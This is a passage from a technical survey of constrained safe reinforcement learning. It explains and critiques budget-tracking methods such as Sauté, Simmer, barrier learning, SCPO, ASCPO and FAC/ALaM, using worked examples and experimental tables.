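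*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a robot that incurs a cost for every moment it spends in a hazard. Two routes to the goal cross inside the hazard, and both are within budget. Suppose the budget is 10, and the first route has a cost of 7 before the crossing and 2 after it, while the second has 2 before and 7 after. A robot that arrives by the first route and leaves by the second incurs a total cost of 14. At the crossing, a policy whose only input is the robot's position can't tell which route the robot arrived by, so to be safe it must always leave by the first route, even if the second is faster.

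Restricting the agent to memoryless policies can lose the entire return. In the left-right problem from the first section, the only memoryless policy that respects a damage budget of 5 goes right at once and earns 0 instead of 5. The agent can avoid this loss by remembering only a count of past damage. For binary damage, Castellano and colleagues prove that policies based on the current state and the remaining budget can match the expected return of any feasible policy that uses the full history.

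### From a constraint to an ordinary decision problem

Sauté RL, the method of Sootla and colleagues, starts the remaining budget $z$ at $d$ and subtracts each cost:

$$z_1 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t.$$

The new value of $z$ depends only on its old value and the current cost, so the pair $(s,z)$ still forms the state of a Markov decision process. If costs are discounted by a factor $\gamma_c$, the update becomes $z_{t+1} = (z_t - c_t)/\gamma_c$. Without the division, the agent would also need to know the time to weight the next cost. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_c = 1$ for Sauté in all their experiments.

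With nonnegative costs, the constraint is simply $z \ge 0$ at every step, so it can move into the reward:

$$\tilde r_n(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z < 0.\end{cases}$$

With a budget of 3 and costs of 1, 0, 2 and 1, an episode runs as follows:

| Step | Budget before the step | Cost | Budget after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | usual |
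| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | usual |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | usual |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | usual |
| 5 and later | −1 or less | any | −1 or less | $-n$ |

After step 3 the agent has used its whole budget but has not broken the constraint. It can still comply if it has a way to avoid all further cost. It exceeds the budget at step 4 and receives the penalty one step later. Since $z$ can't rise again, the penalty lasts for the rest of the episode. If the episode ended after step 4, this formula would never penalize the agent for exceeding the budget, so a program for short episodes should check the budget after each step instead of before it.

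The result is an unconstrained problem with the usual Bellman equation:

$$V_n(s,z) = \max_a \left\{\tilde r_n(s,z,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_n(s',\,z - c(s,a))\right]\right\}.$$

Sootla and colleagues prove that this equation holds for every finite $n$, and that some optimal policy depends only on $s$ and $z$. They assume bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and outcome probabilities that change continuously with the state and action. In practice, a wrapper around the environment adds one number to the observation and replaces the reward after the agent exceeds the budget, so the learning algorithm doesn't need to change.

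With an infinite penalty, any policy that has a positive probability of overspending has an expected return of minus infinity. A policy with a finite return therefore stays within budget with probability one, and for such policies the new reward equals the old one. So an optimal policy of the infinite-penalty problem also solves the almost-sure problem if its return is finite. If no policy stays within budget with probability one, every return is minus infinity and the theorem cannot be used to choose between policies.

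### What a finite penalty still permits

The practical algorithm has to use a finite penalty $n$. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows, but they add that the policies need not converge in every setting.

Suppose the agent has no budget left and can act carefully or quickly. The careful action earns nothing and costs nothing. The quick one earns 1 but incurs a cost with probability $p$. Let all later rewards be zero for an agent within budget, and let $m$ steps remain after this one. The quick action is better whenever

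$$p < \frac{1}{n\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^m)}.$$

The right-hand side is positive for every finite $n$, so there is always some risk that the optimal policy will take. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest acceptable risk is:

| Penalty $n$ | 1 step left | 10 steps left | 100 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.16% |
| 200 | 0.51% | 0.053% | 0.0080% |
| 100,000 | 0.0010% | 0.00011% | 0.000016% |

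The agent accepts more risk near the end of an episode, when fewer penalised steps remain.

A finite penalty limits the total risk of overspending if some policy can stay within budget. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignore discounting, and suppose the penalty $n$ applies from the step that overspends. In an episode of $H$ steps, a policy that overspends with probability $P$ earns at most $H - nP$ on average, while a policy that never overspends earns at least zero. The optimal policy therefore has $P \le H/n$. For 200 steps and a penalty of 100,000, this bound is 0.2%. With a penalty of 200, it is 1 and rules nothing out. In a deterministic system, however, a deterministic policy either always or never overspends from a given start, so any $n$ of at least $H$ removes the violations. Finite penalties are therefore a problem mainly when outcomes are random. Sootla and colleagues tested them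 on a double pendulum, which is deterministic.

Raising $n$ also makes learning harder. In that test, the budget was 40 and the program varied only the penalty. The costs below are per episode, and "return" is the original task reward without the penalty:

| Penalty $n$ | Mean return | Mean cost | 95th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
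| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

Even a penalty of zero kept at least 95% of episodes within budget, probably because the task gives positive rewards and going over budget stops them. The penalties differed in their effect on the rarest episodes, which these percentiles do not show. Episodes with unusually high cost became less common as $n$ rose from 0 to 100, then more common at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute the reversal to numerical problems, because the network must fit task rewards between 0 and 1 alongside penalties thousands of times larger.

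*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) avoids huge penalties by giving up the almost-sure requirement. Its extra state variable records how far total cost has run over its allowance. The method penalizes the agent when this excess grows and returns the penalty when it shrinks, with a fixed ceiling on the penalty per unit of excess. For finite problems that meet certain conditions, the paper proves that the total violation over $T$ steps grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ with high probability, so the average violation per step tends to zero. The method therefore suits a limit on long-run average cost, but not a strict budget that the agent must never exceed, even temporarily.

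### What the Sauté experiments found

Sootla and colleagues added the wrapper to several standard algorithms and compared the results with Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms and with CPO. The tests covered a pendulum that must swing up from one side, the double pendulum, a robot arm that must avoid a region, and two Safety Gym robots that must reach a goal behind a fixed hazard. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes.

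On the pendulum, with a budget of 30, every test episode of the three main Sauté versions stayed within budget, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it in some episodes. The wrapper also worked with two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, with some loss of reward. Sootla and colleagues describe the resulting policies as safe with probability one, but the tests can't establish that, because 500 independent episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of up to 0.6%.

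In a further comparison, they measured cost during training. The base algorithm was Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. One rival, CVaR-Lagrangian, limits the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes. The budget was 10 for the robot arm and 20 for the Safety Gym point robot:

| Method | Arm: mean cost | Arm: 99th percentile | Point robot: mean cost | Point robot: 99th percentile | Point robot: return |
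|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 18.2 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 55.1 | 2.89 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.77 |
| CPO | 10.0 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 58.0 | 2.93 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.4 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 55.1 | 2.96 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 7.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 33.0 | 2.90 |

In the point-robot comparison, Sootla and colleagues set the Safety Gym budget to the average cost of the unconstrained policy. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian therefore had almost nothing to correct, and both met the average limit they are designed to enforce. Their high percentiles are weak evidence of how well either algorithm enforces that limit.

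Sauté also exceeded its safety budget in some Safety Gym episodes. The paper reports a few such episodes for the point robot, and the car robot's figures imply the same. The car's mean training cost was 0.22 and its 99th percentile was zero, so at most about 1% of episodes had any cost, and those must have averaged roughly 22 or more, against a budget of about 20. The policies also learned to avoid the hazard almost entirely instead of using the budget. In most test episodes, the point robot got as much reward as with TRPO-Lagrangian, but in a few the policy seemed to prioritize safety over the task, which lowered the average reward.

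Sootla and colleagues also removed each half of the method in turn. Without the reshaped reward, the agent behaved like unconstrained TRPO, as expected, since nothing then discouraged it from exceeding the budget. Without the remaining budget in the state, the double-pendulum agent kept its cost well below the limit and lost a lot of reward, because it could not observe how much of the budget was left. The same change made little difference on the single pendulum, because all episodes there begin near the same position and the agent has usually accumulated about the same cost by the time it reaches a given state. Testing only on such a task would suggest that the extra variable is unnecessary.

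Because the budget is only the starting value of $z$, one policy can work for several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those values, although some episodes exceeded the budget. Drawing a random budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode improved compliance.

### Raising the budget during training

The same flexibility allows the budget to change while the agent learns. Sootla and colleagues noticed that training with a smaller budget usually produced a smaller burst of cost early on, so their second method, Simmer, starts with a small budget and raises it towards the real one.

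One version uses a PI controller, a standard device in control engineering that reacts to the current error and to the sum of past errors. The designer supplies a schedule of reference budgets $d_k^{\text{ref}}$. After training round $k$, the program compares the reference with the worst observed episode cost $C_k$ and adjusts the budget:

$$e_k = d_k^{\text{ref}} - C_k, \qquad d_{k+1} = d_k + \text{clip}\left(K_p e_k + K_i \sum_{i \le k} e_i\right).$$

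The constants $K_p$ and $K_i$ set how strong each reaction is, and clipping limits the size of any single change. If the worst cost is above the reference, the error is negative and pushes the budget down.

The other version, Q-Simmer, uses a few fixed budget levels and learns whether to lower, keep or raise the budget after each round. It receives its highest reward for lowering the budget when costs are too high and for raising it when they are well below the current level.

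On the pendulum, both versions reduced the number of training episodes that went over budget compared with ordinary Sauté. The PI version did better, but it relied on a hand-written schedule. Neither removed the initial burst of violations. Sootla and colleagues call this burst inevitable for their approach, because an agent with no model of its environment has to encounter a cost before it can learn to avoid it.

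Simmer was also tested on six Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25 on average cost, against PID-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on cost with a more elaborate controller. Simmer raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Its cost per step over all of training was 22% to 30% lower than the baseline's, while final costs were similar. Returns were close on most tasks, but on one car task Simmer earned 24.0 and PID-Lagrangian earned 27.5.

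Much of this gain follows from the schedule itself. On the first task, PID-Lagrangian's training cost was 2.51 per 100 steps, or about 25 per 1,000-step episode, which is its limit. An agent that trains for equal time under budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25, and uses each in full, averages 17.5 per episode, or 1.75 per 100 steps, close to Simmer's 1.77. The experiment shows that an agent can start under a strict limit and end with similar performance, but not that it explores more safely at any given limit.

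Adding the remaining budget $z$ to the state helped even without a schedule. On the pendulum, a Lagrangian method with an average limit had trouble converging until it received $z$ as an input, after which its mean cost almost never exceeded the limit. The policy could then track how close it was to a violation during the episode, whereas the original version got feedback that it had exceeded the limit only after the episode ended.

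### Separating safety from reward

Sauté still mixes safety and reward in one value function, which is why the size of the penalty matters. In *Assured RL*, Castellano and colleagues keep them apart. They consider finitely many states and actions and a binary signal, where $D = 1$ means damage and any damage violates the constraint. For a policy $\pi$, the barrier function $B^\pi(s,a)$ is zero if the agent avoids damage with probability one after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and minus infinity otherwise. If $Q^\pi$ is the expected return with an infinite penalty for damage, then

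$$Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + B^\pi(s,a).$$

The equation holds with $Q^\pi$ on both sides because $B^\pi$ is zero for a safe pair and both terms are minus infinity for an unsafe one. It is useful because the agent can learn $B^\pi$ from damage alone, without any reward, and then use it to discard unsafe actions before comparing returns.

The learning rule starts with $B = 0$ everywhere. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with damage $d$, it sets

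$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a').$$

The logarithm is zero if no damage occurs and minus infinity if it does, which rules out the action from then on. The last term propagates this value backwards, so an action also becomes unsafe if it leads to a state where every action is already ruled out.

On the staircase from the previous section, the robot first learns which actions in cell 1 can end in a fall. Once it has ruled out every action in cell 1, if it slides there from cell 2, it also rules out the action it took in cell 2. The rule therefore finds the same doomed states as backward induction, but from experience instead of a model. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves that barrier learning takes a finite expected number of steps, although it can't avoid violations along the way.

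The rule uses no learning rate or averaging, because one case of damage is enough to show that an almost-sure constraint has been violated. A table can also store minus infinity to ban an action, which avoids the finite-penalty problem. However, a single false reading from a damage sensor would permanently ban a safe action. The rule in this form also requires a table, and a neural network that shares estimates between similar states could not apply it.

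### The smallest budget that is enough

In their later paper, Castellano and colleagues allow up to $\Delta$ units of damage per episode. The barrier function then depends on the remaining budget $k$ as well. More budget never makes a safe action unsafe, so for each state and action it is enough to store one threshold, the smallest budget with which the agent can be sure of staying within its limit. This minimum budget satisfies

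$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}} \left[\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_d$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 if it can't. The minimum assumes that the agent will choose well later, and the maximum assumes that chance will go as badly as possible.

Suppose a robot can leave a yard over gravel or down a ramp. The gravel always causes one unit of damage. The ramp is normally harmless, but there is a 1% chance that the robot slides into a ditch, and climbing out causes two units. The gravel therefore requires a budget of 1 and the ramp a budget of 2, although the ramp's average damage is only 0.02. With one unit left, the robot must accept certain damage on the gravel to rule out a small chance of exceeding the budget on the ramp. With two units left, it can take whichever route has the higher reward. If it has none left and must leave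 the yard, it is in a doomed state even though it has not yet exceeded its budget.

A policy that depends on the state $s$ and remaining budget $k$ is feasible exactly when it never picks an action $a$ with $k_*(s,a) > k$. These thresholds depend only on the environment, so the same table works for every budget and reward. Sauté has no such table, so its agent has to learn through penalties that a budget of 1 is already too small for the ramp.

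In the left-right problem, going left needs a budget of 1 and going right needs none. Castellano and colleagues also consider a version in which going left causes damage only 60% of the time. With a budget of 5, the budget-tracking agent earns a reward of 8.3 on average and never less than 5. The best memoryless policy with an expected damage of 5 earns the same average but gets less than 5 in 43% of episodes. In this problem, the stricter constraint also makes the reward more predictable without lowering its average.

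To compute the thresholds, the algorithm starts with zero for every pair and applies the equation repeatedly. The equation has many solutions, because adding the same whole number to every threshold in one solution gives another. Starting from zero leads to the smallest solution. McMahan and Zhu extend budget tracking to anytime constraints, where computing an optimal policy can become intractable.

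The algorithm needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If every possible outcome has probability at least $\mu$, Castellano and colleagues show that

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

samples of each state-action pair reveal all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\mu = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that means 1,590 samples per pair, or 636,000 in all. If the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a million, the number rises ten-thousandfold. A designer who does not know $\mu$ can't tell when to stop sampling, and until the agent has seen every damaging outcome at least once, some of its thresholds may be too low.

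## Training a policy under a limit on its worst step

A total budget lets an agent offset one high-cost step with several low-cost ones. When the limit applies to each step separately, only the worst step matters. As before, an agent can learn to respect such a limit by using an extra number in the state that summarises the past.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (SCPO), use this device to train an end-to-end policy, a single network trained to maximize reward within the limit without a model of the environment or a separate monitor to check its actions. They argue that a monitor is only as reliable as its learned estimate of danger. Some monitors also resample actions from the policy until one passes, which takes time. Others replace the estimate with a linear approximation, which adds a second source of error. An end-to-end policy avoids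 this delay and this extra error, but it has to learn about violations by causing them. Zhao and colleagues state that no method can guarantee safety at every step during training without prior knowledge of the system. For safety-critical uses, they strongly recommend adding a monitor to the trained policy.

### Turning the worst step into a sum

A limit on every step gives 1,000 constraints for an episode of 1,000 steps. SCPO replaces them with a single constraint on the largest cost in the episode. The difficulty is that the standard theory of policy updates applies to sums, not to maxima. SCPO therefore carries the largest cost so far, $M$, in the state and counts only the amount by which each new cost exceeds it:

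$$M_1 = 0, \qquad D_t = \max\{c_t - M_t,\ 0\}, \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t.$$

With costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, an episode runs as follows:

| Step | Cost | $M$ before the step | Increment $D$ | $M$ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The increments add up to 0.7, the cost of the worst step, while the costs themselves add up to 1.5. Each increment depends only on the extended state $\hat s = (s, M)$ and on what happens next, so the result is still a Markov decision process. Zhao and colleagues call it a maximum Markov decision process. Its constraint is

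$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} D_t\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\max_t c_t\right] \le w.$$

The sum must be undiscounted, because a discounted sum would not equal the maximum. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a first violation of cost 1 at step 500 would add less than 0.01 to the sum.

As with the reachability value, the maximum gives the policy no incentive to recover after the worst step. Once $M$ has reached 0.5, further costs of up to 0.5 do not increase it.

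Zhao and colleagues' new constraint is stricter than the limit on expected cost at each step that they start from, although they present it as a rewriting of that limit. In the first section's example, each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% risk of a violation. If each violation has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.001 at every step, but the expected maximum is about 0.63.

A limit on the expected maximum cost is still much weaker than a limit on every transition with probability one. An expected maximum of 0.1 allows a cost of 1 in one episode out of ten. Zhao and colleagues state that violations remain possible during deployment because their theory holds only in expectation.

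### One training update

SCPO is a trust-region method like TRPO. The advantage $A(\hat s,a)$ of an action is the extra return it brings compared with the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. The cost advantage $A_D(\hat s,a)$ is the corresponding change in the future increments. From runs of the current policy $\pi_k$, the algorithm looks for a new policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(\hat s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta,$$

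$$J_D(\pi_k) + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\left[A_D^{\pi_k}(\hat s_t,a_t)\right] + 2H\epsilon\sqrt{\delta/2} \le w.$$

The states in these expectations come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The last term accounts for the new policy visiting different states from the old one.

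Zhao and colleagues prove that the left-hand side of the cost constraint is never smaller than $J_D(\pi)$, so an exact solution satisfies the limit on the expected maximum after every update. They also bound how much the return can fall in one update. For this bound, they assume that the current policy already satisfies the constraints, because otherwise the algorithm may have to give up reward to correct a violation.

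The correction for changed states can be large. With the experiments' settings, $H = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.02$, it equals $200\epsilon$, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 adds 0.2 to the bound. But when Zhao and colleagues plotted the bound during training on one task, it was only about 0.001 above the true value, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. For an update of the full permitted size, a gap this small would require an $\epsilon$ of about five millionths. The implementation may therefore use a much smaller correction than the theorem's worst case.

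The algorithm replaces the objective and the cost constraint with linear approximations, and the limit on policy change with a quadratic one. If no policy satisfies all the approximate constraints, it takes a recovery step that ignores reward and only reduces the cost. The program then tests the proposed change on the collected data and shrinks it by a fifth after each failure, up to 100 times. If the policy is over the cost limit and no change brings it within the limit, the program accepts one that does not increase the estimated cost.

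### Learning from mostly zeros

To estimate cost advantages, SCPO trains a critic to predict how much further the maximum will rise. In the example above, the targets before each of the four steps are 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. If 96 more steps follow without a higher cost, their targets are all zero. A critic that always predicts zero is then right for 96% of the data but useless for avoiding hazards.

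SCPO therefore discards zero targets at random until they no longer outnumber the nonzero ones. On a drone task with eight hazards, this gave higher reward and brought the cost close to zero. Repeating the nonzero targets instead did not produce promising results.

Discarding zeros also distorts the estimates. If 4% of all targets are positive, balancing the data keeps only one zero in 24. In a state where the maximum rises in 4% of cases, it then appears to rise in half of them. Some of this error cancels because an advantage depends on the difference between two estimates, but part of the improvement may come from a critic that overestimates danger.

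### The comparison with other methods

Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods on 14 navigation tasks in an extended version of Safety Gym. The robots ranged from a point with two controls to a two-legged walker with ten. Entering a hazard costs more the deeper the robot goes, while touching a pillar costs 1 per step. All constrained methods had a cost limit of zero. The table gives the average total cost per episode at the end of training for a selection of methods and tasks:

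| Method | Point, 8 hazards | Point, 4 pillars | Swimmer, 8 hazards | Walker, 8 hazards | Drone, 4 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 0.541 | 0.428 | 0.484 | 0.327 | 0.301 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.512 | 0.279 | 0.421 | 0.219 | 0.199 |
| CPO | 0.294 | 0.552 | 0.420 | 0.178 | 0.361 |
| Linear safety layer | 0.868 | 0.255 | 9.605 | 0.986 | 0.053 |
| Iterative safety layer | 0.592 | 0.298 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.126 |
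| SCPO | 0.143 | 0.006 | 0.153 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

SCPO had the lowest cost on four of these five tasks, and its return was within 3% of the unconstrained policy's on all five. Its largest loss of return across the 14 tasks was about 7%, with eight pillars. But SCPO did not eliminate violations. With four pillars, the average cost implies contact in at most about one episode out of 156. With eight, the average cost rose to 0.26, or about one step of contact every four episodes. These figures are averages over only two training runs per method.

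The safety layers, which correct each proposed action, did badly on some robots. On the swimmer, the linear version had 20 times the cost of an unconstrained policy. Zhao and colleagues blame its linear model of the cost, which becomes inaccurate when a robot's motion is highly nonlinear. The results on the drone fit this explanation. The same layer had the lowest cost of any method there with four hazards, and with one hazard its cost was 0.004, compared with 0.042 for SCPO. The results are evidence against using this kind of layer on a swimmer or a walker, but not against correcting actions in general.

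### Better constraint or better optimisation?

At a limit of zero, the expected total and the expected maximum allow the same policies, for the reason given in the first section. The differences in the table must therefore come from how well each method optimises. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the failure of CPO and the Lagrangian methods to their formulation, which limits a discounted total rather than the maximum.

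With a positive limit, CPO and SCPO can allow different policies. Suppose one policy skims the edge of a hazard for 100 steps at a cost of 0.05 per step, and another cuts through the middle in one step at a cost of 0.5. The first policy has a total cost of 5 and a maximum of 0.05, while the second has a total and a maximum of 0.5. CPO with a limit of 1 on the total allows only the second policy, whereas SCPO with a limit of 0.1 on the maximum allows only the first. The experiments do not test a case like this.

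SCPO may optimise better at zero for several reasons. With pillars, a robot that gets stuck for 300 steps adds 300 times as much to the total cost as one that touches a pillar once. CPO may therefore learn mostly from the few longest contacts, while SCPO treats every first contact alike. SCPO also uses undiscounted costs, receives $M$ as an input and trains its critic on balanced data. Of these, only the balanced data has a published ablation. Giving CPO an undiscounted critic and $M$ as an input could show how much the maximum itself contributes.

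Two other results point to optimisation. When Zhao and colleagues scaled up the penalty in TRPO-Lagrangian on the point robot with eight hazards, cost fell considerably, but reward grew much more slowly. As the first section described, He and colleagues brought both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian close to zero violations by changing only the cost signal.

The theorem behind SCPO does not explain its success with a limit of zero either. The update constrains an upper bound on the new policy's expected maximum cost, which can't be negative. An exact update could therefore meet a limit of zero only by moving directly to a policy with no violations. Until it reaches such a policy, the algorithm depends on its approximations and on the recovery step.

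### Allowing for the spread between episodes

A low expected maximum can hide a few very bad episodes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (ASCPO), therefore add the variance. Let $X$ be the largest cost in an episode, with mean $E$ and variance $V$. The new constraint is

$$E + kV \le w,$$

where the designer chooses $k$. The variance has two parts. One measures how much outcomes vary between episodes from the same start, and the other measures how much the average differs between starts. If half of all starts always lead to a maximum of 0 and the other half to 0.2, the variance of 0.01 comes entirely from the starts. If every start leads to 0 or 0.2 with equal probability, the same variance comes entirely from chance within episodes. The method limits both parts, so it also covers policies that favour safety from some starting positions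 and reward from others.

To turn this into a probability, Zhao and colleagues use a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution, the chance of exceeding the mean by $t$ or more is at most $V/(V+t^2)$. Setting $t = kV$ gives

$$\mathbb{P}\left[X \le E + kV\right] \ge 1 - \frac{1}{k^2V+1} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{k^2V_{\min}+1},$$

where $V_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that any policy in the search can have. The guaranteed probability approaches 1 as $k$ grows, but with a small variance it does so slowly. For $V = V_{\min} = 0.01$:

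| $k$ | Margin $kV$ | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |

A $k$ of 10 guarantees only that at least half of all episodes stay within the limit. A 99% guarantee needs a margin of 1, so the limit must be at least 1. If no step can cost more than 1, every policy already satisfies such a limit and the constraint adds nothing. The true probability of staying within the limit may be much higher than the guaranteed one, because the inequality has to hold even for the worst possible distribution.

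Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would make the setting easier to interpret. A margin of ten standard deviations guarantees 99% whatever the variance is. With the variance, the guarantee for a given $k$ depends on both the variance and the units of cost. Measuring costs in centimetres instead of metres multiplies $V$ by 10,000, so the same $k$ gives a different guarantee.

A more serious problem is that the theorem gives no useful guarantee at a limit of zero, which is the limit in all the ASCPO experiments. The proof assumes that $V_{\min}$ is positive, but then $E + kV$ is positive for every policy whenever $k$ is, so no policy can satisfy the constraint. If the search includes a policy that never violates the limit, that policy's variance is zero, so $V_{\min}$ is zero and the probability that the formula guarantees is also zero.

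The program also departs from the theorem in other ways. The exact bound on the variance contains several worst cases over all states, which are hard to estimate from samples. Zhao and colleagues replace one with a number chosen by hand and others with averages. They also tune a factor that should equal 1 in theory, because this works better. These changes may well help training, but the proven probability does not apply to the trained policies. The bound as printed also appears to have a sign error. It contains a correction proportional to $h(1-h)$ for a horizon of $h$ steps, which is negative for every $h$ above 1, although the correction should make the bound larger.

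ASCPO keeps the balanced critic data and adds a penalty whenever the critic's predictions rise during an episode, because the remaining increase in the maximum can only shrink as the episode goes on. That is true of the outcome in a single episode, but the critic should predict an average over possible futures, which can rise. For example, a robot's chance of a violation may rise from 1% when it is far from any hazard to 90% when it is heading for one. The penalty still reduced costs faster on the four tasks where Zhao and colleagues tested it.

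### What ASCPO achieved

The experiments covered seven robots and 19 tasks, some with moving hazards. Zhao and colleagues report that ASCPO brought the cost close to zero faster than the other 11 methods, including SCPO and two methods that limit the average cost of the worst episodes. In a closer comparison on four robots, it had the lowest average cost per episode and kept the highest costs down. It needed less than 1% more computing resources than the alternatives.

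On the swimmer with one hazard, ASCPO reportedly kept the highest cost within the limit in 50 episodes from each of five starting states. As with the Sauté tests, so few episodes cannot rule out a violation rate of about 1%, and the results provide little evidence about other starting states.

One exception was an older method that had a lower cost per step on the drone with eight hazards, although its reward rose slowly and erratically. Another was the Lagrangian method, which did well on the same measure in three other tasks. Zhao and colleagues explain that its robots took longer to reach the goal, which spread the cost over more steps. The same reasoning applies to their earlier result with SCPO on a humanoid robot. SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other methods, because the robot took longer routes around hazards. When the limit is zero, cost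 per episode is more informative, since extra steps outside a hazard do not undo a violation.

Zhao and colleagues also rank the methods with a score that averages three ratios: the method's return divided by that of unconstrained TRPO, and TRPO's cost per episode and cost per step, each divided by the method's. ASCPO leads by a wide margin, but the score barely depends on return. SCPO's earlier results with four pillars would score 26.7 by this formula, and would still score 26.5 if the policy had lost half its return.

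### A separate weight for every state

SCPO and ASCPO place one constraint on the whole episode. Another approach constrains every state separately and gives each its own penalty. An ordinary Lagrangian method uses a single weight, or multiplier, to penalize cost in every state. If a robot needs a high multiplier to stay safe in a narrow corridor, the same multiplier makes it needlessly slow in an open hall. A lower multiplier suits the hall but allows violations in the corridor.

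Ma and colleagues introduced per-state multipliers in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), known as FAC. Let $V_c^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards. Each state has the constraint $V_c^\pi(s) \le d$ and a multiplier $\lambda(s)$. The policy minimises

$$-J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_s\left[\lambda(s)\left(V_c^\pi(s) - d\right)\right],$$

while each multiplier follows the violation at its own state:

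$$\lambda(s) \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\ \lambda(s) + \alpha\left(V_c^\pi(s) - d\right)\right\}.$$

A table could hold the multipliers for finitely many states, but in a continuous state space, a neural network maps each state to its multiplier.

As in reachability constrained reinforcement learning, a state's multiplier can settle only if the state is feasible. Suppose $d$ is 0.1 and even the safest policy has an expected cost of 0.5 from some state. With $\alpha = 0.01$, every update adds at least 0.004 to that state's multiplier. After 100,000 updates the multiplier is at least 400, and without a cap it keeps growing as long as training continues.

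A very large multiplier can identify an infeasible state, but a network does not confine it to that state. For the car at 10 m/s, being 9.9 m from the wall is infeasible and being 10.1 m away is feasible. These inputs are so similar that a network that outputs a very large multiplier for the first will probably do so for the second. The policy then avoids states that it could safely use.

Even so, the separate weights seem to have helped in the SCPO experiments. FAC had a lower cost per episode than the single-multiplier method on most of the 14 tasks, including 0.13 against 0.22 on the walker. On the swimmer with eight hazards, its cost was higher, at 0.56 against 0.42.

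### Making the multipliers settle

The main practical problem with FAC is that training oscillates. A multiplier changes only after the policy has violated the constraint, and it stays high for a while after the policy has become safe. The policy therefore alternates between taking too much risk and too little.

A simple example shows the cycle. A vehicle chooses a speed $x$ between 0 and 2, its reward equals its speed, and the limit is 1. With multiplier $\lambda$, the policy minimises $-x + \lambda(x-1)$. The best speed is 2 if $\lambda$ is below 1 and 0 if $\lambda$ is above 1. No multiplier makes the correct speed of 1 the only best choice.

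*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, introduces a method called ALaM that adds a quadratic penalty to the objective. In this example, the policy then minimises

$$-x + \frac{1}{2\rho}\max\left\{0,\ \lambda + \rho(x-1)\right\}^2,$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier update is the same as before, with $\rho$ as the step size. Starting from $\lambda = 0$ with a step size of 2, the two methods behave like this:

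| Round | Plain method: $\lambda$ | Plain method: speed | ALaM: $\lambda$ | ALaM: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

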